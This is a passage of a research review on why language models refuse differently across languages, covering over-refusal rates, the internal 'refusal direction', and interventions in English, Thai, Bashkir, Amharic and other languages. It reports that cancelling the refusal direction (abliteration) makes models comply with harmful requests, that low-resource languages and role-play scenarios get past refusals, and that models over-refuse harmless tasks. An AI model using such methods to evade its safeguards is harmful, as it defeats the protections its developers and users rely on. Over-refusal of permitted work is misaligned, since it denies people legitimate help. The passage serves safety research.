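Both predictions of the English-word explanation hold for some models, but neither holds in general. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups, such as what a certain kind of person "is known for", in English and in machine-translated Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language.

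The researchers conclude that the refusals are consistent with a reaction to English wording. The result could also occur if GPT-5.2 could identify the groups by their Swahili names but did not associate those names with a sensitive subject. Native speakers also found errors in the Swahili, including a wrong word for Sikhs, but these are unlikely to explain all 169 cases.

Some of the refusals that disappeared in Swahili may have been useful. The sentences contain nothing harmful, but they invite generalisations, and a judge model found stereotypes in 43.4% of GPT-5.2's English completions. For sentences about race and ethnicity, the share was 39.2% in English and 51.2% in Swahili.

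*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) studied a more clearly harmless task, rewriting hate speech in polite language. GPT-4o mini refused or moralised in 11.78% of cases when the hate speech was in English, but in only 1.09% after the researchers translated the same texts into Chinese. If the translations were as offensive as the originals, the language made a large difference. The researchers suspect that refusal rates are low in Chinese more because models fail to detect offensive content than because they have better judgement.

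Their other results suggest that the models were not simply reacting to English words. Only about 20% of the refused texts from the same English dataset contained a swear word, and a text's overall toxicity seemed to matter more. Gemma 2 9B refused Spanish hate speech at rates above 40%, higher than any of the nine models reached on an English dataset. However, the Spanish texts came from a different collection and may have been more offensive.

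Neuwinger and colleagues' survey of released models also found mixed results. Most of the models refused more harmless HarmBench requests in English than in other languages, but the results for Llama-3.3-70B contradicted both predictions.

Translating harmful requests can even make models refuse them more often. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested harmful requests hidden in role-play and found that refusal rates were higher in Bengali than in English, by 27.8 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 41.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. A judge model rated 99.7% of the translated prompts as keeping their intent, so mistranslation is an unlikely cause. The paper attributes the gap to the models following long role-play scenarios less competently in languages other than English. A scenario that an attacker writes to get around refusals may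 work in English but fail in Bengali, even if the model is no better at recognising the harmful request.

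## What happens inside the model when the language changes

A model that answers a harmful request in Bengali may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Refusal rates cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers have measured models' internal states as the models process the same requests in different languages.

### The refusal direction

A model has a separate internal state for every token at every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, each state is a list of 3,584 numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated the refusal direction, which abliteration erases, as the difference between two averages:

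r = (1/n_H) · Σ_H h(x) − (1/n_N) · Σ_N h(x)

Here h(x) is the state for request *x* at a chosen layer and token. The first sum runs over *n_H* harmful requests and the second over *n_N* harmless ones. If states had only two numbers, with averages of (7, 3) for harmful requests and (2, 3) for harmless ones, r would be (5, 0), and only the first number would distinguish the two kinds. The position of a request's state along r corresponds to the refusal score in the earlier examples.

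A difference between averages is only a correlation, and could come from the topics or length of the requests. Researchers therefore change the state along the direction while the model is running and see whether its answers change. Arditi and colleagues found that cancelling the direction made chat models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them start refusing harmless ones. This shows that the direction influences refusal, at least in English.

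### One direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues, whose survey found weak refusals in Yoruba, repeated this test across 14 languages. They calculated a direction for each language from translations of the same 128 harmful and 128 harmless English requests. They then cancelled the direction from one language while the model answered harmful requests in another.

Cancelling the English direction made models comply with harmful requests far more often in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to roughly 90% or more in all the languages where the models normally refuse. In Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B already complied 57% of the time, cancelling the English direction raised the rate to 87%. Adding the English direction instead cut Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages and to 28% in Yoruba.

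The effect was specific to this direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, cancelling it cut refusals in English from 99% to 2% and hardly changed the model's score on a knowledge test. Cancelling a difference between averages from another layer left refusals at 55%, and cancelling one from another token position left them at 100%.

If Thai refusals had their own mechanism, cancelling the English direction would leave them intact, so the result is evidence against a separate refusal mechanism for English. It does not prove that the directions are identical, since different directions can have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing an unsafe request or an unclear one, but steering a model with them changed its behaviour in much the same way. However, Wang and colleagues also compared the refusal directions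 themselves and found them close to parallel across languages.

To find out why models still answer harmful requests in some languages, the researchers then measured how well the models' internal states for harmful requests separate from those for harmless ones. They used the silhouette score, which compares each request's average distance to other requests of the same kind (*a*) with its average distance to requests of the other kind (*b*).

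silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A harmful request whose average distance is 6 from other harmful requests and 10 from harmless ones scores 0.4. An average score near zero means the two groups overlap heavily.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

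All three models separate harmful from harmless requests best in English. The internal states for harmful requests that a model answered usually lay between the two groups. Moving these states towards those of refused requests made the models refuse at least 75% of the harmful requests they had answered, in each of six languages.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models share one way of refusing across languages but often fail to represent a harmful foreign-language request as clearly harmful, which is the failed-recognition explanation. If the models had a separate refusal rule for English, we would expect harmful and harmless requests to be well separated in Thai and the refusal direction to work only in English.

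The silhouette scores support this only weakly, because they do not track refusals well. By this measure, Llama separates Yoruba requests better than German ones, yet it refuses far less often in Yoruba. The researchers attribute this to Yoruba requests forming groups that are compact but close together.

The shared direction also does not rule out a subtler dependence on English. In the earlier example of an English-specific rule, harmful and harmless requests score 8 and 2 in English, and 4 and −2 in Latvian. The difference is six points in both languages, so a direction calculated separately in each would look the same. The subtraction cancels anything a language adds to the scores of all its requests, so the four extra points for English would show up only in the scores themselves.

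### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, published in October 2026, Anastasiia Ivanova repeated these interventions on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model already complied with about nine in ten harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so cancelling a direction could not raise those rates much. Ivanova therefore calculated what share of the possible increase each direction achieved:

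normalised effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Cancelling the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 0.24 to 0.99. The normalised effect is (0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.99, so almost no refusals remained. The table gives this measure for every combination, calculated from less rounded rates.

| Direction taken from | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
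|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The Belarusian direction controls refusals in English almost as well as the English direction does, although Belarusian is a low-resource language. The Bashkir direction has no effect in English, and cancelling it made the model comply less often in Bashkir.

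Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably control refusal in any language. This is too strong for Tajik, because cancelling the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. The figures for requests in Bashkir and Tajik are also uncertain, because the model had refused only about 70 of the 572 requests in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik, so an effect of 0.56 in Tajik is about 26 requests.

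How well the model separates harmful from harmless requests follows a similar order. The silhouette score is 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. Yoruba scores low here, as its weak refusals would suggest, but it did not in the earlier study.

A refusal direction may be weak partly because the model seldom refuses in that language. Wang and colleagues calculated each direction only from harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse, and Ivanova followed their method. If a model answers nine in ten harmful requests in Tajik, there are few such requests to average, so the resulting direction may be noisy. Translation errors could add to the noise. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

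Adding the English refusal direction, by contrast, still lowered compliance with harmful requests, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can evidently refuse requests in Bashkir when its internal state is pushed far enough in that direction, but the requests themselves seldom push it that far. The test used only harmful requests, though, and adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless ones.

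### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues looked for the English direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, published in August 2026, native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. The team then calculated how much of the English direction each language's own direction retains:

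retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. For Twi in Qwen2.5-7B, the dot product of the English and Twi directions is 20.04, and the dot product of the English direction with itself is 233.81, so the retained share is 20.04 / 233.81 = 8.6%. The table gives the percentages for the literal translations.

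| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

In 11 of the 12 cases, less than 10% of the English signal remains, and in six of those the share is negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, where 27% remains. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili.

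A low share can mean that a language's direction is shorter than the English one or that it points elsewhere. For Twi in Qwen, the direction is about 60% as long as the English one, and the similarity between the two is only 0.14, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Most of the loss therefore comes from the difference in where they point.

Cultural wording made little difference by comparison. Within each language, the directions for literal and localised questions had similarities between 0.95 and nearly 1. The difference between Twi and English in these models affects literal translations too.

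The study is correlational. Oppong and colleagues did not change the models' states to see what happened to refusals, and they did not measure how often the models gave harmful answers. They calculated the probability of a set of stock refusals, which averaged about 1%, but a model can refuse in other words or in another language.

The harmless text is a further problem because its source varied by language. The harmful questions in all languages came from one collection, but English, Twi and Amharic each had their own dataset of harmless examples, while Hausa and Swahili shared a multilingual one. The Twi direction therefore measures the difference between the harmful questions and an English–Twi translation corpus, which may differ from the English comparison in subject and style as well as in harm. This could make the two directions differ even if the model recognised harm equally well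 in both languages. Wang and colleagues, and Ivanova, avoided the problem by translating the same harmless requests into every language.

### How a shared mechanism can stay inactive

The three studies seem to disagree about whether languages share a refusal direction, but they looked in different places.

| Study | Languages besides English | Layer | Token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 12 fairly well-covered languages and Yoruba | the most effective one, such as about 12 in Llama | the most effective one after the request |
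| Ivanova | Belarusian, Bashkir, Tajik, Yoruba | 30 | fourth from the end |
| Oppong and colleagues | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | 16 | last |

The choice of languages alone could explain much of the disagreement. Nearly all the evidence for a shared direction comes from languages with plenty of text and tools, while nearly all the evidence against it comes from languages with little of either.

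How closely the directions for two languages align also depends on the layer. The Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, but the two align better at layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction aligns best with the English one at layers 20 to 25. Oppong and colleagues reported their main results for layer 16 in all three models, so those results could miss a signal that appears at other layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that in Qwen and Gemma, signals of harm peaked only in the late layers for all eight languages tested, while Llama showed a different pattern.

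The token position may matter most, because a model can represent harmfulness at one position and refusal at another. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared models' internal representations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer still resembled other harmful requests at the end of the request, but by the end of the prompt they resembled the harmless requests that the model answers.

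To check that the harm and refusal directions were different signals, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Moving the model's internal state along the harm direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Moving it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same change makes a model refuse ordinary requests. In Llama 2, the similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

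Recognising harm and producing a refusal are separate steps, and a model can use the same refusal mechanism across languages while recognising harm less reliably in some of them. Cancelling the English refusal direction also disables refusals in other languages, which shows that they share the mechanism. But the model may still fail to refuse a harmful request in Bashkir because it doesn't recognise the harm.

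The distinction also weakens part of the case for failed recognition. Wang and colleagues and Ivanova measured how well the model's states separate harmful from harmless requests at a point after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that states reflect whether the model is about to refuse. If a model is about to answer a harmful Yoruba request, its state there should resemble those of harmless requests whether or not it detected the harm. Poor separation there may therefore show only that the model does not refuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers a stage after recognition.

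### Recognised but not refused

Aziz, Hanif and Koto argue for the opposite explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested the same three models as Wang and colleagues in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9% in low-resource ones.

Researchers calculated one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in other languages. The scores usually distinguished harmful from harmless requests. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, including several in which the model seldom refused.

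This is consistent with the low silhouette scores, because two groups can overlap in most respects and still be easy to tell apart in one. Silhouette scores fall when requests vary widely in any respect, such as topic or length, while the AUC depends only on their order along one direction.

Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower, so they were less likely to reach the level at which the models refuse. This is close to what the earlier example predicts for a refusal rule tied to English, or at least to well-covered languages. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold. Aziz and colleagues used such a classifier, with 32 examples of each kind, to decide when to strengthen or weaken the direction. Refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals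 of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of them. In Qwen, it had detected the harm in 68% of them, but the model still did not refuse after the team strengthened the direction, so a better threshold would help little there.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, dispute the claim that recognition is intact. The harmless requests in such tests are usually ordinary instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones, so a classifier can succeed by detecting topic or phrasing. Balani and Panda trained a classifier on English states only and tested it in nine other languages. One test used ordinary instructions as the harmless requests, and the other used XSTest. The table gives the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B.

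| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

When harmful and harmless requests sounded alike, the classifier's AUC fell by an average of 0.276 in the three low-resource languages but by only 0.003 in English. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, showed nearly the same pattern. In Amharic, the classifier could tell harmful requests from everyday ones but did little better than guessing when the harmless requests resembled harmful ones.

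Translation errors may explain some of the drop. One mistranslated word can erase the difference between a harmful XSTest request and its harmless counterpart. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and compared them with the originals. The back-translations from Telugu and Vietnamese matched the originals about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Overall translation quality therefore does not fully explain the drop, although an average over whole sentences can hide the loss of a crucial word.

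Tokenization may also contribute. Qwen's tokenizer uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, compared with about one in Chinese, and languages that need more tokens tended to lose more. But Hindi lost far less than Amharic despite needing about as many tokens, and nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training text.

The drop also shows only that a classifier trained on English requests fails on Amharic ones. One trained on Amharic requests might do better. Because Balani and Panda read the model's state at the end of the prompt, they may have captured its tendency to refuse as well as its recognition of harm.

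Both sides can be right about different requests. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 4.4% of the harmful Amharic requests in the test by Aziz and colleagues, though most were blatant. On a similar set, Balani and Panda's classifier separated harmful Amharic requests from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The information needed to refuse a blatant request was therefore available, but the model did not use it. For requests whose harm depends on a word or two, the model seems to fail to detect the harm at all. Lowering the threshold for refusal in Amharic would then catch the blatant requests, but the model would also refuse many harmless ones that sound similar.

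A model's ability to recognize unsafe requests in a language also seems to depend on how well it knows that language in general. *LASA* (2026) describes a classifier trained on a model's internal states in English, Chinese and Korean. The classifier's accuracy at telling safe from unsafe requests in other languages rose with the model's general ability in those languages, then levelled off. A shortage of pretraining text would explain this better than a shortage of safety examples.

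### When the late stages differ

Evidence from one Indian model suggests the opposite, that recognition of harm is shared across languages while refusal is more specific to each one. Kompella and Mahajan studied this model, Sarvam-30B, in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. Its middle layers represent harm in closely matching ways in English and Indian languages, though the English signal is at least one and a half times as strong.

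Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of the many small networks, called experts, in each layer. For each language, researchers listed the ten experts in a layer whose use was most closely linked to harm. At layer 11, each Indian language's list shared five to seven experts with the English list. At layer 18, the last layer, they shared at most two. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same decline in overlap. English refusals may therefore rely on experts in late layers that Tamil or Punjabi requests seldom reach.

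The shared signal still influences refusal. When the researchers strengthened the harm direction at every step of the answer, Sarvam refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random change of the same size affected about 13% of the harmful requests. The gap between harmful and harmless requests is better evidence that the model can use its recognition of harm than a result from harmful requests alone would be.

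The overlap between experts is only a correlation, and different experts may perform the same function. Sarvam also reasons before it answers, mostly in English even when the request is in an Indian language, so its refusals may develop differently from those of Llama or Gemma. Still, the results give reason not to assume that everything after recognition is common to all languages.

### What the measurements imply about overfitting

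Among well-covered languages, the mechanism that produces refusals looks largely shared. A refusal direction extracted from Thai can control refusals in English, and one from Belarusian does almost as well. The shared neurons that Miao and colleagues found and trained are further evidence of this. A model that had only memorised a refusal rule for English would not behave this way.

Harmful requests in Yoruba, Bashkir or Amharic often fail to shift the model's internal state far enough to trigger a refusal. Scarce pretraining text could cause this by leaving the model with a poor grasp of the request. English-heavy safety data could also cause it, even when the model understands the request. If training links refusal to the internal states that harmful English requests produce, requests in a language that produces rather different states may not trigger it. The model would then have overfitted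 in how it triggers a refusal rather than in how it carries one out.

None of these studies varies the safety data, so they cannot separate the two causes. The direction that Thai shares with English in Llama 3.1 could have come from English examples that transferred to Thai, or from the Thai examples in Meta's safety data.
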